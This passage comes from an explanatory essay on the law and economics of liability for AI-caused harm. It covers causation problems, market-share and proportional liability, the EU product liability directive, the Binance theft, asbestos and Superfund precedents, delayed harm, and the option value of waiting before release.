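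If the government provided the top layer of cover free, developers would have no financial reason to avoid the largest disasters. Trout proposes that it charge premiums based on risk, which would work like a tax on risk and could pay for safety research. To set those premiums, officials would need the kind of estimate that Weil doubts they can make. If they couldn't set a sensible price, they would have to make safety measures a condition of cover and inspect developers themselves.

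## What if nobody can show whose system caused the harm?

Insurance and bonds pay out only when a victim can show who owes the money, and the victim of a crime committed with AI may be unable to do that.

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. In a civil case, the claimant must show a probability above 50% that the act made the difference. The claimant recovers the whole loss at 51% and nothing at 49%.

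This lets a company escape liability if it consistently causes a minority of similar injuries. Suppose criminals use cloned voices to steal $100,000 from each of 1,000 people. One developer's model produced the voices in 300 of these cases, but nobody can tell which 300. The model contributed to $30 million of losses, but each victim can show only a 30% chance that it was involved, so all 1,000 lawsuits fail and the developer pays nothing. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997), a survey of the economic literature, reports that scholars call this problem "recurring misses". A developer whose model produced 60% of the voices, on the other hand, could have to pay for all 1,000 thefts.

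Ben-Shahar credits Kaye with a defence of the threshold. If a court rejects a $100 claim that has a 30% chance of being right, it makes a $100 mistake 30% of the time, or $30 on average. If it awards $30 instead, it pays a deserving victim $70 too little 30% of the time and charges an innocent company $30 too much 70% of the time, for an average mistake of $42. The threshold therefore leads to smaller errors on average in court, but it gives the company no reason to prevent the thefts.

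### What a 30% chance does to the precaution

If victims of the $100 billion disaster had only a 30% chance of identifying the developer and holding it liable, the $200 million precaution would save the developer $150 million in expected damages. The developer wouldn't buy the precaution, even if it could afford to pay for the whole disaster.

A developer with only $30 billion in assets would also save $150 million. But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, show that the two problems can affect precautions differently. Suppose another precaution leaves the chance of disaster at 1% but halves the damage to $50 billion:

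| | Value to society | Saving with a 30% chance of liability | Saving with $30 billion in assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution that halves the chance | $500 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Precaution that halves the damage | $500 million | $150 million | $0 |

The developer with $30 billion loses everything in either disaster, so it gains nothing by making the disaster smaller, whereas the developer that may escape identification gains something from both precautions. Courts could correct the second developer's incentives by multiplying damages, as Polinsky and Shavell proposed, but the award would have to be $333 billion.

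### Repairs from toxic-harm law

Courts have faced this problem with drugs and industrial poisons. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman said she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and she couldn't tell whose pills her mother had taken. California's Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved it couldn't have made the pills her mother took.

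Market share worked as a measure of causation because the pills were interchangeable, but AI models aren't. A popular model with strong safeguards might cause less fraud than an obscure one with none, yet its developer would pay more under a market-share rule. Sindell also knew that the drug was DES, whereas a fraud victim may not know that the criminal used AI.

Ben-Shahar explains that market-share liability can also weaken the incentive to be careful, because one company's precautions reduce its rivals' bills. If the developer in the running example had 20% of the market, the $200 million precaution would reduce its own payments by only $100 million and its competitors' by $400 million. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had more than 40% of the market.

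Under proportional liability, each defendant pays a share of the damages equal to the probability that it caused the harm, however the court estimates that probability. A developer whose system was used in 30% of the voice-cloning thefts would pay $30,000 to each of the 1,000 victims. The total of $30 million equals the harm its system caused, so the developer would have the right incentive to prevent the thefts. But courts would have to estimate a precise probability in every case, and more people would sue more defendants. The estimates would be poor for new models, because their developers have little reason to study how often criminals use them.

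English courts relaxed the rule on proving causation for workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. Doctors couldn't tell which exposure was responsible. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords held that an employer was liable if it had wrongfully and materially increased the worker's risk. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the Lords limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk. Parliament quickly reversed that limit for mesothelioma, so a victim can collect full compensation from one liable employer that is still solvent.

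The judges have kept this exception narrow. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have blinded him. The House of Lords refused to infer that the oxygen was to blame, and it left that result in place in *Fairchild*. Many AI cases would look more like *Wilsher* because the possible causes are of different kinds. For example, a hacker may have succeeded because of a model, a stolen password or a careless employee.

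Some American scholars would go further and make a company pay as soon as it exposes people to a risk, before anyone is hurt. Someone with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 would receive $1,000. Ben-Shahar notes that this could produce better incentives than waiting for the harm, but the people who later suffer it would receive far too little, and few people would bother to sue for $1,000.

Courts can also make the defendant disprove causation. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who couldn't show whose pellet had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that he hadn't caused the injury. This rule is reasonable when there are two suspects and both were careless. If it applied to the voice-cloning thefts, a developer that couldn't rule out its own model could owe $100 million for $30 million of harm. Under strict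 liability, that risk might drive a useful product off the market.

A proposal by Porat and Stein, which Ben-Shahar describes, seems better suited to AI. They would hold liable whoever created the uncertainty about causation or could most easily have prevented it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what users ask it to do. If it chose not to, it would be liable for the resulting uncertainty, which would give it a reason to keep the records, although it would also need to protect its users' privacy.

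### Proving that carelessness mattered

Under negligence, the claimant must also show that the harm resulted from the defendant's carelessness, not merely from its product. In the simplest economic model, courts ignore this requirement, and a developer that skips the $200 million precaution is liable for every disaster. With a 30% chance of being held liable, it would expect to pay $300 million, so it would buy the precaution. But half of those disasters would have happened even with the precaution. If courts hold the developer liable only for the other half, its expected payment falls to $150 million and it skips the precaution, as it would under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan reach the same conclusion in their general model.

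Real courts could be even more lenient. Because the precaution halves the risk, there is exactly a 50% chance that it would have prevented any particular disaster. That isn't more likely than not, so a court relying on these figures alone would award nothing.

Weil uses the difficulty of this kind of proof to argue for strict liability. Suppose a developer carelessly skips safety tests and its model later gives someone dangerous advice. The victim must show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or withheld the model. That is hard to show when the system's inner workings are opaque.

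Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the rules on causation when applying them strictly would defeat a class of reasonable claims. For example, if a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the user would have followed a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a lung disease after a government hospital prescribed an excessive dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it.

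Ramakrishnan also mentions *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a captain refused to turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The sailor might well have drowned before anyone could have rescued him, but the shipowner had to pay full damages. Judges tend to be more lenient about proof of causation when there is strong evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks uncertainty about causation is a reason to keep negligence liability. Under strict liability, judges might dismiss more of these cases because they wouldn't have heard evidence of fault.

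That answers much of Weil's objection when everyone knows which model was involved, but it doesn't much help victims of voice cloning, who don't know which developer to accuse of carelessness.

#### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" that would let juries infer carelessness when a model does something plainly wrong. Without it, a claimant needs enough evidence of a specific failure to get the case to a jury, which often requires an expert witness. The idea comes from an old rule about accidents that seldom happen without carelessness, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. Many American states already apply a similar rule to defective products.

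He suggests two ways of defining a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. Either test would cover a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide. The law professor Anat Lior similarly argues in Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining its software.

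The doctrine would help claimants who can't find an expert. Many independent specialists used to work for frontier developers, and some may still own shares in them. Organisations that test models also depend on developers for access. But a claimant would still have to prove that the malfunction caused the injury. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI has pointed to the boy's existing mental illness. A jury that agrees the chatbot behaved terribly may still have to decide whether he would have died without it.

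### Supply chains, criminals and small losses

Several companies may contribute to one AI product. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American developer. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient could probably sue the local company, but the developer's responsibility is unsettled. The local company may have too little money to pay, and a judgment against the developer may be hard to enforce abroad.

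Even a court with all the facts might struggle to divide liability. Ben-Shahar gives the example of two fires, one with a 10% chance of destroying a field and the other with a 20% chance, which together have a 50% chance. Neither fire alone accounts for the extra 20 percentage points, and there is no logically required way to split them. A model and the tools that another company connects to it could combine in the same way. Courts can hold both companies liable for the full amount and let them argue over their shares afterwards, so that the victim doesn't have to wait.

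When a criminal misuses a model, the developer can argue that the crime would have happened anyway. Suppose five models could each have written the same malicious code. Each developer could truthfully say that the criminal would otherwise have used one of the other four. A strict but-for test would then excuse all five developers, although the crime might have been impossible if all five models had refused. American courts sometimes avoid this result by asking whether each contribution was a substantial factor in the harm.

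A company that made a crime possible can sometimes be liable even though someone else chose to commit it. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's Supreme Court recognised that a laboratory holding anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and use as a weapon. A developer that let someone steal a model capable of designing pathogens could face a similar claim. Claims over ordinary theft may be harder to win. Law360's *OKCoin Beats $2M Hacker Crypto Theft Suit* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a case against a cryptocurrency exchange, ruling that its alleged lack of safeguards didn't make it liable for what thieves took.

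The need to prove causation can also reward a developer for releasing a model in a more dangerous way. A hacker who uses a model on the developer's servers may leave a record in the logs, but if the developer publishes the weights, the hacker can run a private copy and leave no such record. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law discourages this because a court may decide that publishing the weights was itself careless. But a court can decide this only if a victim first finds out which model the hacker used.

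Some harms are too small or too widely spread for any one victim to sue. If an AI pricing tool overcharges five million people by $20 each, they lose $100 million in total, but none of them would hire a lawyer over $20. A class action could combine their claims if customers discover the overcharge. Other victims know they were harmed but can't show what caused it. Suppose a new model raises the number of frauds in a country from 10,000 a year to 13,000. Each victim has only a 23% chance of being one of the extra 3,000. On those statistics alone, no victim could win unless the model had more than doubled the number of frauds, which would raise that chance above 50%.

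### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026) summarises the company's account in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June, a Binance engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to empty the exchange's wallets.

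Observers disagreed about how much AI had mattered. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). The security executive Ori Segal thought the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's own AI. He told The Jerusalem Post, "None of it required a model", referring to the other steps (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Landymore emphasised that the first engineer had clicked on a malicious advertisement while trying to install an AI coding tool (*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* Vibe Coding, 2026).

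That engineer's interest in AI is a weak reason to blame the company that made the coding tool, even though it may well have been a but-for cause of the theft, since the attackers might never have found his colleagues if he hadn't clicked. Ben-Shahar describes an 1899 case in which a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. The streetcar would have been somewhere else if the driver had obeyed the speed limit, but speeding didn't make a tree any more likely to hit it. Similarly, the engineer could have clicked on a malicious advertisement for almost any software. The toolmaker would be more responsible if it had carelessly made its product easy to impersonate.

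There is less evidence about the attackers' own use of AI. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no sign that AI agents had carried out the attack, but thought its speed suggested that the hackers had used AI to improve their methods. The hackers destroyed logs that might have shown how they got in. If they did use a commercial model, Binance would have to find out which one, and then show that the attack would have failed without it. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies involvement, so neither the group nor the government is likely to help.

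Binance knows that the attackers used its internal tool, but a court would need to know whether they could have reached the two developers' systems without it. Suppose the tool ran on another company's model, Binance sued that company, and experts estimated a 30% chance that the theft would have failed without the tool. Binance would get nothing under the ordinary rule, but proportional liability could let it claim 30% of the roughly $3.45 billion that nobody had frozen or intercepted by 3 November, or about $1 billion.

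Market shares wouldn't help, because Binance already knows which tool the attackers used. Shifting the burden of proof to the model's developer wouldn't make much sense either, since Binance decided what the tool could access and should have the best records of what it did. The developer could also point to Binance's own mistakes, such as the overly broad deployment permission on Segal's list of what went wrong.

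### Europe's new rules of evidence

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law partly to deal with technical products whose failures are hard to prove. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to show carelessness.

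A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the request proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the company to present the evidence in a form that people can understand. The directive also tells courts to presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
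|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
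| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, but the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The presumption about obvious malfunctions goes further than Ramakrishnan's doctrine, under which the jury could still reject the claim. Under the directive's preamble, where proof is excessively difficult, someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system's characteristics make causation hard to prove.

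The directive also helps victims when several companies are involved in supplying a product. A victim can sue the maker of the final product or of a defective component, and can collect the full amount from either if both are liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer. A company can't reduce what it owes by showing that a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage along with the defect.

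But the victims of voice cloning would probably still lose. They don't know whose product to blame, and a court is unlikely to treat a 30% chance as "likely". Their loss is also purely financial, which the directive doesn't cover. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless they use it only for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work at all. Binance couldn't claim under the directive, and neither could a job applicant whom a biased algorithm rejected. Developers who supply free, open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt.

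In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have filled some of these gaps. It would have covered fault-based claims under national law, including claims by companies and claims for losses such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases they would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the AI system's output, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

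In February 2025, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. The rejected job applicant must therefore rely on national rules of evidence, which differ across the 27 member states.

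## What if the harm appears years later?

A claim can fail because too much time has passed, even when everyone knows whose system caused the harm. Suppose the developer's model writes a flaw into software that hospitals and power companies use, and attackers find it 20 years later. The $200 million precaution still prevents $500 million in expected harm, but the developer must pay for it now, while it would pay any damages two decades later.

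A company discounts distant payments because it can invest the money in the meantime. If it expects to earn r a year, a payment of D due in T years costs it only D / (1 + r)^T in today's money. A technology company might expect a 10% return, while a government acting for future victims as well as present ones might use a discount rate of 2%.

| Years until the harm | Saving as the developer values it (10%) | Saving as society values it (2%) |
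|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $500 million |
| 5 | $310 million | $453 million |
| 10 | $193 million | $410 million |
| 20 | $74 million | $336 million |
| 40 | $11 million | $226 million |

With a 20-year delay, the developer declines the precaution, although society still wants it. At the developer's 10% discount rate, the precaution stops paying for itself once the delay reaches nearly ten years. A court could raise the damages to compensate, but it would have to charge $453 billion for a $100 billion disaster to make the developer value the precaution as highly as society does.

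### What disappears in 20 years

Delay also makes it less likely that anyone will collect the damages. In Shavell's model, a company takes account of q, the chance that someone sues it, as well as the harm h and its own assets A. With discounting added, a developer that spends c on care has an expected cost of:

c + p(c) × q × min(h, A) / (1 + r)^T

As T grows, q and A may shrink too. If a developer has a 3% chance of going out of business each year, it has only a 54% chance of surviving for 20 years. Even a patient developer that discounted at 2% would then value the precaution at $183 million, less than it costs. (Investors who demand 10% are partly charging for the risk of failure, so using that rate here would count the risk twice.)

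The people who made the decision will also have left. Executives who expect to leave within a few years have almost no reason to fear a disaster that can't happen for 20 years. The engineers who remember why the company dropped a safeguard will have left too, so a claimant may struggle to find witnesses.

Records can also be lost before a claim is made. GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, explains that there may be no accurate employment records for people who worked with asbestos decades ago. Whoever assesses their claims must then rely on other people's testimony or on professional judgement. If lost evidence halved the chance of a successful claim, the precaution would be worth only $37 million to the developer that discounts at 10%.

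### Legal deadlines and undiscoverable dangers

The law also sets deadlines for suing. A limitation period gives victims a fixed time to sue, and often starts only when they discover the injury. A period of repose usually starts when the company sells the product, so it can end the company's liability before the injury appears. A 1994 American law, for example, barred most lawsuits over small planes more than 18 years old. Such deadlines protect companies from claims they no longer have the evidence to answer, and eventually let them and their insurers rule out new ones.

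The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), sets both kinds of deadline. Victims have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation also expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury appeared too slowly for them to sue within ten. A patient whose tumour grew slowly after a chatbot's bad advice could therefore have up to 25 years. People injured in the 20-year disaster wouldn't get the longer limit, because their injuries would appear as soon as the attackers struck. Their rights would have expired after ten years, while the flaw was still hidden.

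If a company substantially modifies a product, the ten years start again for the modified version. Unless other safety rules define a substantial modification, a change counts as one only if the original risk assessment didn't foresee it and it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Routine updates to an AI model probably wouldn't qualify.

A company can also escape liability under the directive by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This also covers knowledge that emerges while the product is still under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that can still update its model may have to keep up with new research. Member states may remove this defence, but any new law that does so must be limited to specific categories of product and serve the public interest.

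The argument for the defence is that a company can't guard against a danger that nobody could have found. But a company that had to pay anyway would have a reason to look harder or release the product more slowly. The defence depends on what science could have discovered, so a developer gains nothing by staying ignorant of published research. However, outsiders can study a closed model only as far as its developer allows, so the developer has some control over what they can discover.

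### Asbestos

Asbestos manufacturers could not have claimed for long that the danger was undiscoverable. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* traces the first warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later, a London doctor treated a man who said nine of the ten people in his workroom had died. The doctor told a government inquiry about the case in 1906, but nobody checked the man's story. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

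In 1930, two British inspectors published a study of 363 asbestos workers. Among those employed for at least 20 years, 66% had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, compared with none of those employed for less than four years. Britain introduced dust controls the next year but brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. In 1955, the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer, a finding the company's directors had tried to suppress.

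The link between asbestos and the cancer mesothelioma became clear in 1960. A few months of exposure could be enough to cause the disease, which appeared about 40 years later on average. Gee and Greenberg describe a "latency lacuna", a gap in knowledge that occurs when conditions change before a slow disease appears. By the time researchers had measured the cancer risk from old factories, manufacturers had reduced the dust and could say that the results no longer applied. AI developers could make the same argument more often, because they replace their models every few months.

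American courts began to hear asbestos cases in the 1960s. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a product liability judgment against asbestos manufacturers for the first time. According to GAO, American asbestos consumption peaked that year, and between 27 million and 100 million Americans were eventually exposed. The early successful cases included evidence that manufacturers had known of the danger and concealed it.

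Discounting alone could have made this liability seem unimportant. At a discount rate of 10% a year, avoiding a $1 million payment in 1990 was worth only about $22,000 in 1950. Manufacturers in 1950 also had no ruling like *Borel* to fear, so their conduct is weak evidence of how companies behave when they expect to pay. Managers may also have misjudged their own interests. Gee and Greenberg quote a former director of Johns Manville, once the world's largest asbestos company, who thought that research, warnings and dust control would probably have saved the business.

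By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed claims, according to RAND, an American research institute. They had named at least 8,400 companies and other organisations as defendants. The litigation had cost about $70 billion:

| Where the money went | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | $30 billion | 42% |
| Defendants' legal and other costs | $21 billion | 31% |
| Claimants' legal and other costs | $19 billion | 27% |

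Johns Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, while it was still profitable, and about 100 companies had done something similar by 2011. American bankruptcy law lets such a company transfer its asbestos liabilities, and some of its assets, to a trust that pays present and future victims. The company can then stay in business without those liabilities. GAO counted 60 trusts, which had paid about $17.5 billion by the end of 2010. Most couldn't pay claims in full and still have money left for people who would fall ill later. The median trust paid 25% of a claim's value, and the lowest rate was 1.1%.

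As the main manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers pursued companies with a weaker connection to asbestos. Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005) point out in *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* that this undermines deterrence. If business leaders believe lawsuits have little to do with their own behaviour, they have no reason to change it.

The American Academy of Actuaries (2007) reported estimates that American asbestos exposure would eventually cost $200 billion to $265 billion. Legal Newsline (2026) reports that lawyers filed 4,244 asbestos lawsuits in 2025, the most since 2017, largely because of claims over talc in baby powder and cosmetics.

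### Superfund

Buried waste can also take years to cause harm. In 1978, chemicals seeped out of Love Canal, an old industrial landfill in Niagara Falls, New York, and President Carter ordered an evacuation. Congress responded in 1980 with the Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, including those they polluted before the law existed. The government doesn't have to prove carelessness, and it can recover the whole cost from any one of several polluters. A trust fund covers the cleanup when the polluter can't pay.

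Akey and Appel report that cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs $43 million on average. The Love Canal cleanup took 21 years and cost $400 million.

Charging companies for past dumping can't prevent that dumping, but companies can learn from it that a future legislature may make them pay for harm that current law doesn't cover. The charges are also arguably unfair, because some of the dumping was legal at the time. The better test of deterrence is whether companies became more careful once they knew about the law imposing these charges.

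*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) compared American states, many of which had their own versions of Superfund. Between 1987 and 1995, the number of states that held polluters strictly liable rose from 27 to 40, while the rest required proof of negligence. Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made spills less severe, once they accounted for states with serious spills being more likely to adopt it. Without that adjustment, it seemed to have no benefit. Their data can't show what the federal Superfund law achieved, because the records began seven years after Congress passed it. The data also cover spills and other accidental releases, which are usually easier to notice than waste leaking slowly from a landfill.

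The study also found signs that large companies had moved risky work to small ones that couldn't pay for the damage. In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company run by two former Allied employees. The government later fined the small company $3.8 million for contaminating its site, but the company was worth only $32 and never paid.

Akey and Appel's evidence is more relevant to delayed harm, because the pollution that rose after the Supreme Court protected parent companies was toxic waste that plants put in the ground. The share prices of the most exposed parent companies also rose by about 1% around the time of the court hearing, so companies and their shareholders evidently take account of cleanup bills that may be years away. But a polluted site stays where it is and chemical tests can show what is in the soil, while a claimant harmed by an old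 AI model may have nothing comparable to examine.

### Making companies pay sooner

Several changes to outcome-based rules are meant to make the company pay before the harm appears. Some American courts allow claims for medical monitoring, which let people exposed to a danger recover the cost of regular check-ups while they are still healthy. If an AI system misread scans from 100,000 patients, and repeating the scan cost $500 per patient, the developer would owe $50 million almost immediately, and doctors would catch some tumours while they could still treat them.

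This repair works only if a useful test exists and people know they were exposed. The payment also depends on the price of the test rather than the size of the harm, so a developer would owe little for a deadly risk that doctors could detect cheaply, and nothing for one they couldn't detect at all.

The same idea could apply to the flawed software. Hospitals could claim the cost of searching their code for flaws as soon as somebody discovered that the model tended to write them. Developers would then have a reason to prevent the flaws, and hospitals could find existing ones before they caused a disaster.

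Liability for exposure to risk would go further by charging the developer for the expected harm when it releases the model. Discounted at 2%, a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster in 20 years costs $673 million today. The precaution would halve that charge, so the developer would buy it to save $336 million. But a court would have to know the risk at the time of release, and nobody could have calculated it for mesothelioma in 1930.

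Many people also filed asbestos claims before they were seriously ill. By the late 1990s, more than 90% of new claimants didn't have cancer, and RAND found evidence that most of these people had no disability yet. Many had to file early or miss the limitation period. Lawyers on both sides worried that paying them would leave too little for people who later became fatally ill. Some courts responded by creating registries, which let healthy claimants file in time and then put their claims on hold. A registry preserves the claim, but it doesn't pay for check-ups or keep the defendant solvent.

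A fund that companies pay into in advance, like an insurance policy or a bond, can outlast the companies. To cover a rare disaster, the fund would need enough money to pay for all the damage, as an insurer would. A developer earning 5% a year on its deposit would have to set aside about $38 billion now to have $100 billion in 20 years. The fund would encourage care only if it charged careful developers less.

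Governments have used funds to compensate people without deciding who was at fault. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes did this for people injured by vaccines, even in countries with weak courts. Tran thinks a similar approach could suit AI, but warns that using public money could leave taxpayers with the losses while developers keep the profits. Under the EU directive, member states may create funds, preferably without public money, for victims when the responsible company is insolvent or no longer exists.

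### Which AI harms could be delayed?

Tran expects some AI harms to build up unnoticed, as small errors and biases accumulate in systems that run for years. The following examples are plausible, though none has a record like that of asbestos:

| Delayed harm | Why it could take years to appear | Records a claimant would need |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool turns away qualified women | Nobody compares its results for men and women | Applications, scores and the employer's settings |
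| An AI agent writes a security flaw into hospital software | Attackers don't find it immediately | The code's history, the agent's instructions and the tests it passed |
| A chatbot tells a user to ignore an early symptom of cancer | The tumour grows slowly | The conversation and the user's medical history |
| A companion chatbot harms a child's social development | The effects become clear in adulthood | Years of conversations and evidence about similar children |
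| AI-generated falsehoods gradually erode public knowledge | No single falsehood does much damage | Probably none that would give one person a claim |

In the first four cases, the claimant would also need to know which version of the model was running. To prove negligence, they would need the developer's safety tests and its reasons for releasing the model. They might also need a working copy of the model, including any hidden instructions and outside tools, to show that a precaution would have changed its answer. Storing one old model is cheap for a large developer, but keeping billions of private conversations for 25 years would be a serious risk to users. Users could keep their own copies, though.

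A mesothelioma diagnosis is itself strong evidence of asbestos exposure, because asbestos is the disease's main cause. Most people claiming for AI harms would lack this kind of evidence, since a late cancer diagnosis or a hospital cyberattack doesn't show that AI was involved.

The EU's rules of evidence offer limited help here, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company still has. A developer that routinely deleted its logs after a year might have nothing to disclose. To prevent this, a government would have to decide which records developers must keep, and for how long, before anyone knew which ones a victim would need.

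## What if the harm cannot be undone?

Complete records help only if a court can still provide a useful remedy, and after some harms it can't. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. Nobody can go back and stop a car from being dented, but paying for the repair compensates the owner. Three narrower meanings of "irreversible" matter for liability: harm that money can't compensate, harm that nobody can physically reverse, and harm that destroys the institutions that would award damages.

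Death is the ordinary example of a loss that money can't compensate. Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010) describes such losses as different in kind, and sometimes unique. Damages can still deter, however. American regulators value a life at $10 million. If courts charged that much for a death, a developer would have reason to spend up to that amount to prevent each expected death. Actual awards can be much lower, because damages for a death mainly measure what the family lost. A company may therefore owe little for the death of a retired person with no dependants, but a legislature could correct that by raising the damages.

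Some physically permanent harm is easy to compensate. The owner of a demolished office block, for example, can use the damages to build another. Liability works less well when permanent harm keeps growing. A carmaker that hears of the first injuries can recall the car, and the prospect of more claims gives it a reason to act quickly. A developer can't recall a dangerous model's weights after publishing them, so it must take all its precautions beforehand. A court would also struggle to set the award. If copies of the model caused $1 billion of harm every year from then on, the present value of that harm would be $50 billion at a 2% discount rate, but the first victims to sue could prove only a small part of it.

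If a disaster destroys the courts, no lawsuit can succeed, so raising the damages makes no difference. Insurance doesn't help, because an insurer has no reason to charge for a catastrophe after which nobody could make a claim. The developer's leaders would still want to protect their own lives, but those are a tiny part of the harm. If each life is valued at $10 million, halving a 1% chance of human extinction is worth $50,000 to an executive and $400 trillion to everyone together. A violent seizure of power would be less final, but it might leave judges afraid to rule against the winners. The law can make developers pay for risks like these only before the disaster happens, for example through punitive damages after a near miss.

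### The value of waiting

Permanence also affects when a company should release a system, because waiting may reveal whether the system is safe. Economists worked out the value of waiting in two papers about land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A government that keeps a forest for now can still clear it later, but it can't undo the clearing. Arrow and Fisher (1974) made a similar argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*.

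Suppose that releasing an AI system now would earn $10 billion this year, plus $100 billion later if the system is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, and a year of study would show for certain whether it is. The developer could release it now, or give up this year's $10 billion and release it next year only if the study shows that it is safe:

| | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
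| Harm is permanent and costs $1,000 billion | $10 billion + $90 billion − $100 billion = $0 | $90 billion |
| Developer can withdraw the system at a loss of $20 billion | $10 billion + $90 billion − $2 billion = $98 billion | $90 billion |

The chance of harm is the same in both rows, but waiting is better when the harm is permanent, and releasing is better when the developer can reverse its mistake with little loss.

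An analyst who compared releasing the system now with never releasing it would find that both are worth nothing on average, and would miss the $90 billion. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains that conventional studies make this kind of comparison. Economists call the gain from waiting option value, or quasi-option value. If R is what a release next year would turn out to be worth, and refusing is worth nothing, then:

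option value = E[max(R, 0)] − max(E[R], 0)

E means the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is the value of deciding after learning whether the system is safe. It is $90 billion, because the developer earns $100 billion in the 90% of cases where the system is safe and refuses to release it in the rest. The second term is the value of deciding before learning this. It is zero, because a release next year would lose $10 billion on average, so the developer would refuse.

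Fisher (1997) shows in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this difference is never negative, and that it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they care only about the average result.

Waiting helps only if somebody learns something. Waiting would be worth $40 billion if the year of study had only a 50% chance of exposing a harmful system, and nothing if the chance were 10% or less. The OECD also found few estimates of how large option value is in practice. A study of forests in Costa Rica concluded that option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than correctly valuing the forest's benefits to other countries. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more before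 deciding greatly affected what people would pay, although the sample was only 158.

### Would liability make a developer wait?

A developer that expected to pay the full $1,000 billion would wait, because its own calculation would match the first row of the table. But releasing now is worth $98 billion to a developer with only $20 billion to lose, even when the harm is permanent. That developer treats an irreversible disaster like a mistake it could correct for $20 billion. It would prefer to wait only if it had more than $100 billion to lose.

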